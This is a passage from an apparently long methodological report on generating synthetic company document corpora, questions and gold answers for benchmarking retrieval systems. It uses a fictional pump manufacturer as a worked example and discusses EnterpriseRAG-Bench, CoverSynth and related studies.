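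Topic splitting keeps the bulk documents from repeating each other. The system divides each source type into topics and subtopics, estimating the number of documents for each, until no branch has more than 500. Harrow's engineering chat might split into seals, motors and test rigs, and test rigs might split again into calibration, repairs and bookings. A model asked for a message about calibration is less likely to drift back to the P4 launch, and the file paths of the message's siblings indicate what they already cover. Sun and colleagues report that this eliminated the runaway duplication, but they give no percentage to compare with the original 40%.

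The same mechanism may make the corpus too regular. The cap limits every branch, and the visible file paths make the model more likely to spread documents evenly within it. In a real company, one product recall can generate thousands of messages while a neighbouring topic generates three. When Sun and colleagues plotted sampled documents by similarity of meaning, the clusters in their corpus were more alike in size and tightness than those in their own company's data. They attribute this to the topic scaffold, but such plots distort distances, so the evidence is only suggestive.

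### Adding noise

A generated archive starts out unnaturally clean. Sun and colleagues add four kinds of mess after the main documents are finished:

- Random misfiling moves 5% of documents to another folder within the same source type.
- Plausible misfiling moves another 3% to a folder that a language model picks as reasonable but not ideal, such as a neighbouring one.
- Near-duplicates repeat a document with some facts changed, possibly in another form. A chat message might update a customer record, for instance.
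- Miscellaneous files put jokes, drafts and other informal material in places like a memes channel.

About 41,000 documents are misfiled. This should have the most effect on an agent that navigates by folder, and much less on a keyword retriever that searches the text of every document. So a builder who doubled the misfiling rate could change how Harrow's three candidates rank without changing the text of any document. The near-duplicates cause more trouble for a system that finds only the older version and reports it as current.

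*WinSyn* also adds distractors once the answers are final. Some are routine notices, such as out-of-office replies. Others contain a mistake that someone later corrects, or concern a similar project with overlapping vocabulary. The pipeline automatically accepts the routine notices and has a language model check that the others don't change any answer. *OrgForge* instead produces much of its noise during the simulation. Its employees chat about their hobbies, and nobody acts on about 15% of customer emails.

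Zhang and colleagues object to adding noise to clean data, because nothing in the business explains it. Their objection concerns damaged tables and documents, but it also applies to Harrow, where the ticket and the minutes show why the purchasing guide is wrong. A near-duplicate with a changed supplier would contradict the original just as clearly, but there might be no other documents to explain the difference. Added noise is still useful for measuring the effect of a known amount of misfiling. For questions about why something changed, simulating the change makes more sense.

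Some of the mess in real documents is hard to generate. Sun and colleagues found that real chat threads contain tangents, misunderstandings and unrelated interruptions, while generated ones stay on the subject. Generated threads are also too long, averaging 3,427 characters, while many real threads are a single message. Generation also introduces errors that no company would make. The first version of the corpus had control characters in file names, and the model tended to invent timestamps like 123456789 and companies called some variant of "ACME". Sun and colleagues removed broken files by hand, but warn that the remaining oddities could give retrievers unintended signals.

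### Keeping events in order

Another common error, which Sutradhar and colleagues call a future leak, is a document that mentions something that happens after the document's date. Future leaks arise easily when a model works from a plan of the whole story. If Harrow's plan includes the switch to Velda in April, a model writing an email dated March may mention Velda as the supplier. The corpus then contains a wrong answer to a question about what the engineers knew in March, and a retriever may get credit for finding the new supplier in an email that should not have mentioned it.

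*WinSyn* guards against timing errors in several ways. A review step looks for and corrects parts of a project description that refer to events outside the project's dates. Date calculations catch projects that start before the work they depend on is finished. The model also answers each question using only diary entries dated before the question.

The emails could still mention events that haven't happened yet. When the model writes an email, its prompt includes fixed answers to questions that employees will ask later, so that the email doesn't contradict them. Sutradhar and colleagues select these answers by date to avoid such leaks. But the answer to a question asked in May may describe events in April, and a model writing a March email would then have those events in its prompt.

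*OrgForge* prevents a different error, in which a reply is dated earlier than the message it answers. Each employee has a separate clock. If the technician reports a leak when her clock is at 11:15 and the clock of the engineer who will answer is at 10:40, the program moves both clocks to 11:15 and then adds the time needed for the reply. When people work alone, only their own clocks advance. The prompts for the planning models also specify that the company existed long before the first simulated day, to keep the models from filling day 1 with documents about setting everything up.

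In *SynthCorp*, a language model proposes a time for each event, and a solver moves any time that breaks a rule to the nearest permitted one. The system then replays the whole calendar against the database and rejects the calendar if a query uses a column before the event that creates it.

Clocks and calendars keep events in order, but a model can still write a memo that contradicts that order, so someone has to check the text. A builder with an event log can easily do part of this check by searching for each new name in documents dated before the name first appears in the log. At Harrow, any email from before April that calls Velda the P4's supplier would be suspect, but one that discusses Velda as a possible replacement would be fine.

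EnterpriseRAG-Bench has no simulated calendar. A model writing a core document can read related documents, but a model writing a bulk document is given only their file paths. The bulk documents are therefore adequate as background for a search test but a poor basis for questions about who knew what and when.

### Comparing the corpora

The sizes below are only roughly comparable because the builders count different things. HERB's 39,190 items include 33,632 individual chat messages, but only 400 documents and 321 meeting transcripts. In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, a whole chat thread counts as one document.

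Harrow could combine two of the methods to generate its 40,000 documents. It could simulate a few hundred connected documents about events like the seal change, keeping a log of the facts, and generate the rest cheaply from a topic scaffold. It would then have to check that the simulated documents don't stand out in length, style or use of real employees' names.

| Corpus | Method | Size | Source of truth | Human involvement |
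|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIKER, by Roig | Templates filled from a database | 110 to 637 documents | Database | Designing the database and templates |
| *CorporateBench*, by Hamilton and colleagues | Text generated from a simulated quarter | 353 to 232,692 documents in four firms | Graph of people, events and dates | Defining the ontology, verifying the queries that produce answers |
| *OrgForge*, by Flynt | Daily simulation, with a model writing the text | 4,788 items in the reference run | Event log | Programming the simulation, configuring the company |
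| *SynthCorp*, by Zhang and colleagues | Business events on a virtual calendar | 5 to about 1,400 documents, plus tables | Hidden simulation log | Describing the business, reviewing event types |
| *WinSyn*, by Sutradhar and colleagues | Story expanded into projects, tasks, diaries and emails | 127 to 181 emails in each of four datasets | Daily diaries | Supplying a story or a few details for one |
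| HERB, by Choubey and colleagues | Questions first, then workflows that leave evidence | 39,190 items | Evidence linked to each question | Writing 41 question templates and nine workflows |
| EnterpriseRAG-Bench, by Sun and colleagues | Connected core plus bulk from a topic scaffold | 511,962 documents | Mostly the generated documents | Developing the scaffold with a model, removing broken files |
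| *ENTLORE*, for contrast | Anonymised real documents | 2,341 documents | Private graph built from company records | Auditing the graph, reviewing questions and the release |

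## Writing the questions and setting their difficulty

Once Harrow has a corpus, it needs questions about the documents. Most builders pick a document at random, give it to a language model and ask for a question that the document answers, so they know a gold document for each question from the start. But the model writes the question with the answer in its prompt, whereas an employee using the search assistant hasn't seen the answer.

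Suppose the April minutes contain the line "Replace the Orrin shaft seal on the P4 with the Velda seal after repeated leaks at customer sites." A model might turn this into "Which seal should replace the Orrin shaft seal on the P4 after repeated leaks at customer sites?" Nearly every word of the question appears in that line, so keyword search will easily find the minutes. A new buyer who has never heard of Orrin would more likely type "P4 seal supplier".

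### How generated questions differ from real ones

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared LLM-generated questions with students' own questions at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions about the faculty's web pages, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. A typical generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" The students' own questions were more like "Session end date?"

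The difference affected the choice of retriever. When Kucia and Gawlik added keyword matching to a vector search, the share of generated questions with the right page in the top five rose from 85% to 90%. On the students' questions, the share fell from 55% to 53%, and each search took 1.7 times as long. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) also suggests that overlapping words are one reason its generated questions were easier than human ones.

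The bias can also go the other way. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) studied the search system of the Danish National Encyclopedia, whose users mostly type the name of a topic, such as "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy). Keyword search finds the article directly from those words. Questions that GPT-5.2 wrote from the articles were longer and shared fewer words with their text.

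This made HyDE, a compute-heavy method, look more useful than it was. HyDE has a language model write an imaginary answer and then searches for similar text. On real queries, it returned documents 14.2 percentage points more often than a plain combination of keyword and vector search. On generated queries in keyword style, the gain was 32.9 points. These figures measure how often the system returned anything, not whether it returned the right article, but they show that generated questions aren't always too easy for keyword search. Harrow's buyer, who types "P4 seal supplier", may be closer to the encyclopedia's users than to the students.

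### Controlling the wording

A builder can measure the overlap between a question and its passage and set a limit. The question generator in *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) sends a question back for rewriting when the overlap exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model also checks for distinctive phrases copied from the passage and for questions that give away their own answer, such as "Did we choose Velda or stay with Orrin?", but it allows ordinary trade terms that a real user would know. Neither check can reject a question outright, so some overlap may remain after rewriting.

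A limit on overlap counts all words equally, whereas keyword search gives rare words more weight. The question "Who makes the gasket for the P4 these days?" shares little with the minutes except "P4", but that may be enough for keyword search to find them. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), which generates questions to train a retriever, therefore tells the model to avoid names and rare words, and measures leaked names separately from general overlap. Between 1.7% and 6.4% of names leaked, depending on the task. Such a rule would be too strict for Harrow, because employees do type product codes.

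EnterpriseRAG-Bench gives some idea of how much wording matters. Its prompt allows moderate keyword overlap in the 175 Basic questions but requires roundabout phrasing with as few shared keywords as possible in the 125 Semantic questions. The procedure is otherwise the same. In tests by Sun and colleagues, keyword search answered 79.4% of the Basic questions correctly and 44.8% of the Semantic ones. Accuracy also fell for vector search, which roundabout phrasing should favour, from 50.3% to 32.8%, and for a file-exploring agent, from 65.7% to 42.4%.

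Vocabulary is probably only part of what makes Semantic questions harder, because their prompt also tells the model to leave out qualifiers and details of scope. For example, "Who makes the gasket?" uses a different word for the seal and also leaves out which pump it belongs to. To find out which change made the questions harder, a benchmark builder would need a version that changes the words but keeps the details.

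### Question types and personas

A model tends to write the same few kinds of question when given a document and no further guidance. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (Filice, Karnin and colleagues, 2025) counters this with several lists of categories. One covers phrasing, from a chatty sentence to a bare search query. Another covers whether the question should use the document's own terms. For a document about the "average discharge" of the Amazon, a question in different terms might ask how much water runs through the river. Other lists contain personas, such as patient and doctor for a medical corpus.

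For each question, DataMorgana draws one category from every list, in proportions the user sets. It puts the categories' descriptions and a random document into a prompt and gets three candidate questions with answers. It then discards any that break the instructions or misstate the document, and keeps one of the rest.

Filice and colleagues tested this with 2,019 questions about 147 papers on coronaviruses. With a plain prompt, 92% of the questions shared a four-word sequence with another question, compared with 37% with DataMorgana. Removing the question types from DataMorgana raised the figure to 91%, while removing the personas raised it only to 40%. This doesn't prove that personas are useless, since there were only four of them, compared with 32 combinations of question types.

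A varied set of questions can also be unrealistic. The diversity measures give higher scores to technical terms, so questions from simulated experts scored as more diverse than questions from simulated laypeople. Someone also still has to choose what share of the questions comes from each group. If Harrow's builder guesses that half come from engineers when most come from buyers, the tool will produce the wrong mix.

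Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *LiveRAG*, compared the difficulty of such categories using 895 DataMorgana questions about web pages, estimating difficulty from the scores of systems in a competition. Questions that kept close to the document's wording were easier, and bare search queries were harder than natural sentences. Questions from simulated experts were slightly easier than those from novices, probably because technical terms help a retriever. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The paper's tables also contradict each other about which end of the difficulty scale is hard, so the directions reported here come from its text.

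### Questions that need several documents

Spreading the evidence across documents also makes a question harder. Sharma and colleagues distinguish two patterns. In an aggregation, each document supplies part of the answer, as in "Which customers have reported P4 leaks?" In a chain, the system needs information from one document to know what to look for next. To answer "When does our contract with Orrin's replacement end?", it must first learn from the minutes that the replacement is Velda and then find Velda's contract. The question must not name Velda, or the system could skip the minutes.

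CoverSynth looks for passages that can support such questions. A model lists the concepts in each passage, and a program links concepts that are similar in meaning or whose passages refer to each other. The program then clusters the linked concepts. Within each cluster, a planner picks groups of two to four passages that a question could require together, as well as passages that disagree. The schedule prioritizes documents with few questions so far.

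The generated questions covered more topics than the human-written ones. On RepLiQA, a collection of fictional documents, the human-written questions missed 57% of topic clusters, while the generated ones missed 2%. On TechQA, a technical-support benchmark, the human-written questions missed 31% and the generated ones missed 18%.

Spreading questions evenly across a corpus helps find weak spots, but real users rarely ask about everything equally. In Kucia and Gawlik's study, one page, the academic calendar, answered a quarter of the students' answerable questions. A system could therefore do well on an evenly spread test and still fail on the page people need most.

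Harder questions don't necessarily distinguish systems better. Carmel and colleagues report that questions based on two documents were harder than those based on one but distinguished less well between the competing systems. A question that every system fails is no more useful for ranking them than one that every system gets right.

### Unanswerable and ambiguous questions

Real users often ask questions that the documents don't answer. Kucia and Gawlik could not match 49% of the students' questions to any single page, because the questions needed live or personal information or were too vague. A question generated from a document always has an answer in that document, so a benchmark builder has to add questions like these on purpose.

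CoverSynth starts from a question with a checked answer and makes one change. With "Who supplies the shaft seal for the P4?", the four kinds of change might produce:

- "Who supplies the shaft seal for the P9?", when the files say nothing about a P9 seal. The system should say that it can't find the answer.
- "Why did we replace Velda with Orrin?", which has a false premise. The system should correct it.
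- "Who supplies the seal?", which leaves out the pump. The system should ask which one.
- "Who supplies the shaft seal for the new pump?", when Harrow has just launched two. Again the system should ask.

One model then checks that the question has the intended fault, and another tries to answer it. The question stays only if the first model confirms the fault and the second fails to answer.

Sharma and colleagues tested six agents on RepLiQA. The agents recognised at least 85% of false premises but only 6% to 42% of questions with a missing detail. There were only nine questions with a false premise and twelve with a missing detail, and the scores measure whether the agent recognised the problem, not how well it replied. The gap is still large enough to suggest that agents tend to guess when they should ask for the missing detail.

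By contrast, all three systems that Sun and colleagues tested scored 100% on the 20 Info Not Found questions in EnterpriseRAG-Bench. An agent wrote these questions after reading a group of related documents, so that each falls just outside what the documents cover. The questions can't distinguish between the three systems, which all used GPT-5.4 to write their answers. Other systems may still fail them, such as Wang and colleagues' agent, which uses a smaller model.

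### When generated questions are easier than human ones

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested whether a language model can replace careful human question writers. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of the reading tests CondaQA, which asks about the implications of negated statements, and DROP, which requires counting, sorting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. Both tests supply the passage, so neither measures retrieval.

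Gill and colleagues found that the instructions given to the original human writers of CondaQA and DROP worked poorly as prompts. At first, only 37.5% of the CondaQA questions and 25% of the DROP questions generated with new prompts were valid, in samples of 16. They then had the model write eight questions per passage and filtered the results, for example to remove questions that needed outside knowledge. In final samples of about 100 questions per dataset, one author judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid.

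The model also wrote edits, which are small changes to a passage or question that test whether a reader has followed the text. In one CondaQA passage, a man loses nearly everything in a fire except a guitar and a car. An edit adds the guitar to what he lost, which changes the answer to the question of whether he could still play it.

Sixteen researchers in language processing judged whether generated or human-written items followed the guidelines better. They preferred the generated items more often in five of six categories, by 32.3% to 19.3% for paraphrased passages but only 35.5% to 32.3% for CondaQA questions. In the sixth, DROP edits, they preferred the human version by 34.4% to 18.8%. Gill and colleagues think the generated items did well because they were simpler and followed the rules more strictly.

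The simplicity of the generated items also seems to have made them easier. Each pair of figures below gives the score on human items and then on generated ones. "All versions" is the share of CondaQA questions that a model answered correctly for the original passage and all three edited ones. The DROP score measures how many words a model's answer shares with the gold answer.

| Model | CondaQA, original passage | CondaQA, all versions | DROP |
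|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 / 79.7 | 39.5 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 / 84.1 | 37.2 / 47.7 | 61.7 / 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 / 83.1 | 41.9 / 52.3 | 74.3 / 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 / 81.4 | 51.2 / 36.4 | 50.5 / 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 / 76.3 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 57.9 / 75.8 |

The model ranking changed a lot on CondaQA. GPT-4o went from last to first on the original passages, and Kendall's tau between the two orders is -0.2. Llama went from first to last on all versions. On DROP, the five models kept the same order, although every score rose by 17 to 24 points.

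Small or unusual samples weaken both results. The generated CondaQA set had only 59 questions for the original passages, so fewer than five questions separate the best model from the worst. The human DROP sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original test, close to its 84.8 on the generated version. Gill and colleagues also dropped generated questions on which fewer than two of three people agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest. Their study is good evidence that valid generated questions can be easier than human-written ones, but weaker evidence about how much easier they are or about model rankings.

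Human questions also vary. In CondaQA they averaged 27 words, against 18 for the generated ones, whereas Kucia and Gawlik found that generated questions were longer. The CondaQA writers were composing a test, while the students in Kucia and Gawlik's study were looking for information, such as when term ended.

### When generated questions are harder

Sharma and colleagues got the opposite result by aiming for difficult questions. They compared CoverSynth's generated questions with human-written ones on RepLiQA and TechQA. On RepLiQA, every tested system cited every gold document in every run for 91% of the human-written questions (118 of 130) but only 12% of the generated ones (12 of 100). On TechQA, the figures were 50% for human-written questions and 23% for generated ones.

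These figures come from nine systems, although the paper's abstract refers to a panel of 12. Three are retrievers that search once, and the other six pair each of two agent programs with three Claude models. The appendix lists three more set-ups, which ran only once and don't count towards the result.

"Every system cited every gold document" is a demanding standard, and it is harder to meet when a question has more gold documents. Of the 100 generated RepLiQA questions, 72 need more than one document, while each human question has a single piece of gold evidence. Another measure compares the passages a system quotes with the gold passages. On that measure, the best system scored 0.47 on generated RepLiQA questions and 0.75 on human ones, but on TechQA it scored 0.52 on generated questions and 0.47 on human ones. The generated TechQA questions are therefore harder than the human ones by the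 citation standard but slightly easier by the passage measure.

Sharma and colleagues also examined how well the questions separate three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They compared each pair of models using two agent programs and two corpora, for 12 comparisons in total. The larger model was ahead, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference that excluded zero, in all 12 comparisons on the generated questions but in only four on the human questions.

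That count assumes that the larger model should score higher. In one of the other eight human comparisons, the interval also excluded zero but the smaller model was ahead, so the human questions separated five pairs in total. With one agent program on the human TechQA questions, Haiku scored 0.47, Opus 0.45 and Sonnet 0.41. That may be noise, or the cheapest model may really quote support documents more precisely. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that finding the expected order doesn't make a benchmark valid. The 12 comparisons show that CoverSynth's questions can separate these models, but not that employees would notice the same differences.

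Harrow may not need harder questions. Both the human and the generated question sets very reliably separated the agents from the one-search retrievers, which is much closer to the choice Harrow faces. Harder questions would help more if Harrow had already chosen an agent and wanted to know whether a larger model was worth the money.

The two studies disagree about whether generated questions are easier or harder than human ones because neither kind has a fixed difficulty. Gill and colleagues kept only the generated questions that followed the rules, and compared them with human questions written to be hard. Sharma and colleagues required generated questions to use unfamiliar wording and draw on scattered evidence, and on RepLiQA compared them with human questions that were simple lookups.

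### How the mix of questions decides the winner

The mix of question types can reverse a ranking even when every question is sound, as the exhaustive questions in Wang and colleagues' tests showed. EnterpriseRAG-Bench has ten question types. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Sun and colleagues report for each of the three retriever designs. GPT-5.4 wrote and graded the answers for all three.

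| Question type | Number | Keyword | Vector | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: one document, moderate overlap | 175 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
| Semantic: one document, roundabout phrasing | 125 | 44.8 | 32.8 | 42.4 |
| Intra-Document Reasoning: distant parts of one document | 40 | 85.0 | 57.5 | 75.0 |
| Project Related: several documents from one project | 40 | 60.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Constrained: details that rule out similar documents | 30 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
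| Conflicting Info: a newer document corrects an older one | 20 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Completeness: every relevant document needed | 20 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Miscellaneous: informal or oddly filed documents | 20 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| High Level: broad questions about the company | 10 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Info Not Found: no answer in the corpus | 20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| **All questions** | **500** | **68.8** | **51.4** | **60.6** |

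Keyword search beats the agent by 8.2 points overall, and the Basic questions account for 4.8 of those points. Vector search comes last even though it used a large commercial embedding model from OpenAI, so Wang and colleagues' similar result is less likely to be due only to their small embedding model. Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models have seen little company jargon in training.

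Now suppose a company's employees ask mostly broad questions and questions about stray files, so that its mix is 20% Basic, 40% Miscellaneous and 40% High Level. The expected scores are:

- keyword search: 0.2 × 79.4 + 0.4 × 85 + 0.4 × 50 = 69.9
- agent: 0.2 × 65.7 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 73.1

The agent now leads by about 73 to 70, although no answer has changed. If half the questions were Completeness and half High Level, vector search would score highest, with 50 to the agent's 47.5 and keyword search's 45.

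These reversals are too weak a basis for choosing a product. There are only ten High Level questions, and the agent got six right while keyword search got five. One more wrong answer would have put the agent behind again in the 73-to-70 example. Sun and colleagues warn that the category is too small to weigh heavily. Distinguishing 50% from 60% with any confidence would take a few hundred questions, so a builder who expects many broad questions has to write many more of them.

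All three systems score 100% on the Info Not Found questions, so these questions add four points to each total but don't help distinguish the systems. If they made up half the benchmark, all three systems would score much higher and the gaps between them would shrink by almost half.

The choice of score can also change which system wins. The agent's answers contained 61.1% of the gold facts on average, against 56.0% for keyword search, so the agent leads on completeness but trails on correctness in the same benchmark. Harrow should decide which of the two matters more to its buyers, and settle the mix of questions, before it sees any results, because otherwise it could find a reason to prefer almost any of the three.

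## Establishing the correct answers and the relevant documents

Harrow's April minutes may not be the only document that answers a question generated from them, since the engineers' chat thread might answer it too. A retriever that returns the thread instead of the minutes then loses recall even though it found a good source. A cheaply generated sales email might also name a third firm as the P4's seal supplier, contradicting the gold answer. A system that answers from the email is then marked wrong for reporting what the corpus contains.

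The larger the corpus, the more likely it is that a document other than the intended source also answers a question. Suppose each other document has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. About 4% of questions would then have a second source in a corpus of 40,000 documents, and about 40% would in a corpus of 511,962. Sun and colleagues expect such cases at their scale and call their gold labels "revisable hypotheses". The choice of gold documents can also affect the ranking of systems, since rank agreement can fall sharply when only the source passage counts as relevant.

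### Answers computed from the simulated world

If a simulation produced the corpus, the builder can take the correct answers from the simulation's records instead of the text. *CorporateBench* gets its answers from hand-verified database queries over each firm's graph of people and events. The answers are names, numbers, dates, yes or no, or lists, so a program can grade them without a judge model. Lists earn partial credit through set F1, which combines the share of correct items found with the share of listed items that are correct. If three customers reported leaks and a system names two of them plus one wrong customer, both shares and the F1 score are 2/3.

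Taking answers from the graph works well for questions like "Who was the buyer's manager in week nine?", but it works for "Why did we change supplier?" only if the graph records reasons. The published question files also don't list supporting documents, so they can't be used to calculate recall.

In *WinSyn*, Sutradhar and colleagues allow longer answers, but a language model writes them from the daily diaries. For a status report, the model drafts an answer from the full text of recent entries and summaries of older ones, citing the entries it used. It then rewrites the answer using the full text of every cited entry. Another model call checks for claims that the diaries don't support. If it finds any, the model tries again, and the pipeline drops the question after a fixed number of failures. Shorter questions go through a similar check.

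The diaries are well organised, and the pipeline selects the relevant ones, so the model has less to misread than it would in the emails. It can still make mistakes, and the model that checks it may miss them. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which tests AI on document work in regulated firms, generates its synthetic documents and their answers without a language model. It argues that an error in the answer key is the only kind that later checks can't detect, because they all compare results with the key.

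In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, a model derives most answers from the generated documents. This raises the risk of wrong answers, but the evidence used is at least in the corpus. The answers to the ten High Level questions instead come from the company overview and list of initiatives, and Sun and colleagues don't guarantee that the documents contain everything needed to answer these questions.

### When the text leaves out the recorded fact

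An answer computed from the simulation log can be correct but impossible to find in the documents. Suppose Harrow's log records that Velda replaced Orrin as seal supplier on 14 April because of leaks, but the model writes in the minutes only that "we agreed to go with the new seal supplier". If no other document names Velda, every system will fail the question, and the benchmark will wrongly count this as the systems' error.

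Flynt argues that correctness in *OrgForge* doesn't depend on how often the text states the logged facts. That is true of the log, but a search system has no access to the log. The text can also contradict the log about what didn't happen. For example, the log may show that a customer never complained, but a model generating a chat thread may add a complaint. Roig's templates largely avoid both problems.

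Sutradhar and colleagues use a model to trace each answer to the emails. It matches the answer's sentences to diary sentences that report concrete actions or decisions, then matches those to sentences in emails. A benchmark builder should remove any claim that the model can't match to an email. Some claims could easily lack a match, because the pipeline writes no email for a day without blockers, collaboration or progress notes, even if the diary describes work done that day.

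The test for whether a text expresses a fact should be strict. *AFCS* (2026), a paper on synthetic training text, counts a fact as covered only if the exact claim can be recovered from the text, including its value, precision and attribution. "A new supplier this spring" would be too vague to count. *Beyond Tables* (2026), which generates documents from databases, also checks whether the whole database can be rebuilt from the text, and repairs the text if it can't. Harrow could run a similar check by giving a model only the documents about the seal change and asking it to fill in the supplier, date and reason.

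These checks can miss invented additions. In *DeepStress* (2026), three annotators compared generated documents with their intended labels and tended to judge documents meant to be factual as non-factual. The paper suggests some documents may be only partly correct. Minutes that name Velda correctly but also contain an invented second supplier would pass a test only for Velda.

### Pooling and voting in EnterpriseRAG-Bench

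Sun and colleagues check only the documents that a retriever is likely to find:

1. They run keyword search, vector search and a file-exploring agent on each question, and pool the results with the original gold documents.
2. Three independent judge models classify each pooled document as required, valid (relevant but not needed) or invalid.
3. An original gold document stays in the gold set unless a majority calls it invalid. A new document enters only if a majority calls it required.
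4. If any single judge's classification matches the original gold set, the original labels stand.

Suppose the gold documents are the ticket and the minutes, and two of three judges classify the chat thread as required too. If the third judge classifies only the ticket and the minutes as required, the gold documents stay the same because its classification matches the original, whereas a majority vote would add the thread.

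Requiring all three judges to agree makes corrections much rarer. If each judge independently has an 80% chance of noticing a missing gold document, a majority will notice it 90% of the time, but all three will only 51% of the time. Requiring agreement also prevents many wrong additions, which is useful because judge models tend to be lenient. Under any voting rule, the judges can't add a document that none of the three retrievers returned.

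The same procedure can run when someone tests a new system that finds different documents. If the required set changes, a model rewrites the gold answer and its list of facts. However, the public leaderboard scores every system against the gold set from the initial release so that results from different months are comparable. Corrections to that set can only appear in a later version.

This keeps the leaderboard's standard fixed, but it also preserves any mistakes in the initial release. Wrong reference answers distort the leaderboard more than missing documents do, because its score combines correctness and completeness and ignores recall.

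### How pooling affects the comparison

The three retrievers in the pool are also the baselines that Sun and colleagues evaluate, so the judges have already considered the alternative documents that these baselines found. A fourth retriever might find a good document that no judge has seen, but under the fixed release that document would not count towards its recall. Recall is therefore fairer for comparing the three baselines with each other than with a new retriever.

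A builder can estimate this disadvantage by leaving one retriever out of the pool, repeating the vote, and measuring how much that retriever's recall falls. If Harrow tests a product with an unusual design, it should add that product's results to the pool before comparing recall.

Sun and colleagues also discarded the questions that needed correction. They had generated more questions than they needed, and sampled the final set from the remaining ones. They had to drop some questions, since a type that allows only one gold document can't include a question with two, but the discarded questions are not a random selection.

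A question is kept if the judges find nothing in the pool that changes its original label. This may favour questions for which the retrievers' results match that label. A question can also be kept because the retrievers found nothing useful, so the remaining questions aren't all easy. On the Semantic questions, recall is only 43% for keyword search, 25% for vector search and 30% for the agent. The filter is more likely to remove questions about topics that many documents discuss, such as the P4 leaks, and employees probably ask about those often.

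Judging errors can make the filter favour the baselines more directly. If keyword search returns the outdated purchasing guide and the judges wrongly call it required, the question is dropped from the benchmark and keyword search's mistake is not counted. Mistakes made only by a retriever outside the pool are not removed this way. It would be better to keep corrected questions wherever their type allows, publish the number discarded from each type, and check whether including the corrected questions changes the ranking.

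### Testing the evidence with a reader model

CoverSynth tests whether gold passages really support their questions. A program first checks that each quoted passage appears word for word in its source. All 929 quotes in the TechQA and RepLiQA question sets passed, but this shows only that the quotes exist. Sharma and colleagues therefore had a reader model, Claude Opus 5, answer the questions under different conditions. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had written CoverSynth's questions. They report three measures:

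- **Sufficiency** is the share of questions that the reader answers correctly from the gold passages alone.
- **Uniqueness** is the share of those sufficient questions that it gets wrong when given only distractors, chosen as the three non-gold passages with the highest word overlap.
- **Necessity** is the share of gold passages in the sufficient questions whose removal makes the reader's answer wrong.

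For example, the question "How much leakage does the FAT allow?" draws on two passages. Passage A, from Harrow's glossary, defines FAT as factory acceptance test. Passage B, from a test procedure, states that a pump may leak at most 2 ml per hour during the factory acceptance test. Given both passages, the reader answers "2 ml per hour", so the evidence is sufficient. Given only three distractors about other leaks and test dates, the reader fails to answer correctly, so the question passes the uniqueness test.

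The reader fails without B, so B is necessary. It probably still gives "2 ml per hour" without A, because B is then the only passage it has and contains an obvious answer. Only one of the two passages is therefore necessary, which gives a necessity score of 1/2. But an employee who didn't know the abbreviation might need A to find B. Sharma and colleagues use a similar acronym as their example of a real dependency when they check questions that require a chain of documents. A low necessity score may therefore mean that a passage is redundant, or that it helps with searching but not with reading.

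Across five corpora, CoverSynth's questions scored 0.70 to 0.97 for sufficiency, 0.68 to 0.99 for uniqueness and 0.49 to 0.67 for necessity. The lowest uniqueness score came from a collection of legal documents with near-duplicates for different clients, where the reader could answer about a third of the sufficient questions from passages outside the gold set. Even a score of 0.99 doesn't rule out other sources of the answer, because the probe covers only a few passages that share words with the gold ones. It could easily miss a passage that uses different words, such as a chat message about "the gasket problem".

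Sharma and colleagues also tested some of EnterpriseRAG-Bench's own questions, which they label as human although a language model wrote them. Sufficiency was only 0.64, possibly because some of the gold sets are incomplete. But the human-written TechQA questions scored only 0.61, so the reader or the grading may also have lowered the scores. Someone would have to read the failed cases to find out.

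### Drawing an audit sample

People should audit a random sample of questions, including ones that every system gets right. If they look only at disputed questions, they will miss cases where the systems make the same mistake as the gold answer. Harrow should draw the sample before discarding anything. The auditors should first see only the question and search the corpus themselves, preferably with a tool that wasn't part of the pool. They should write down an answer and its sources before they see the gold labels. Two people should audit each question separately and then discuss any disagreement.

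The audited sample can be small compared with the corpus. For example, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) checks the factuality of a synthetic corpus of 455 million tokens with a random sample of 150 sentences. If a share e of the gold labels is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error among n randomly chosen questions is about 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. The table gives the lowest error rate at which this chance reaches 95%, assuming the auditors recognise every error they see.

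| Questions audited | Detectable error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The number of questions to audit depends on the gap between the systems' scores. In Sun and colleagues' tests, keyword search beat the agent by 41 correct answers out of 500. Correcting one wrong label could take a point from keyword search and give one to the agent, so in the worst case 21 wrong labels, or 4.2%, would reverse the order. Finding no errors in 60 audited questions would not quite rule out an error rate that high, but finding none in 150 would.

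If the auditors do find errors, the estimate of the error rate is much less precise. Ten errors in 100 questions would be consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 17%.

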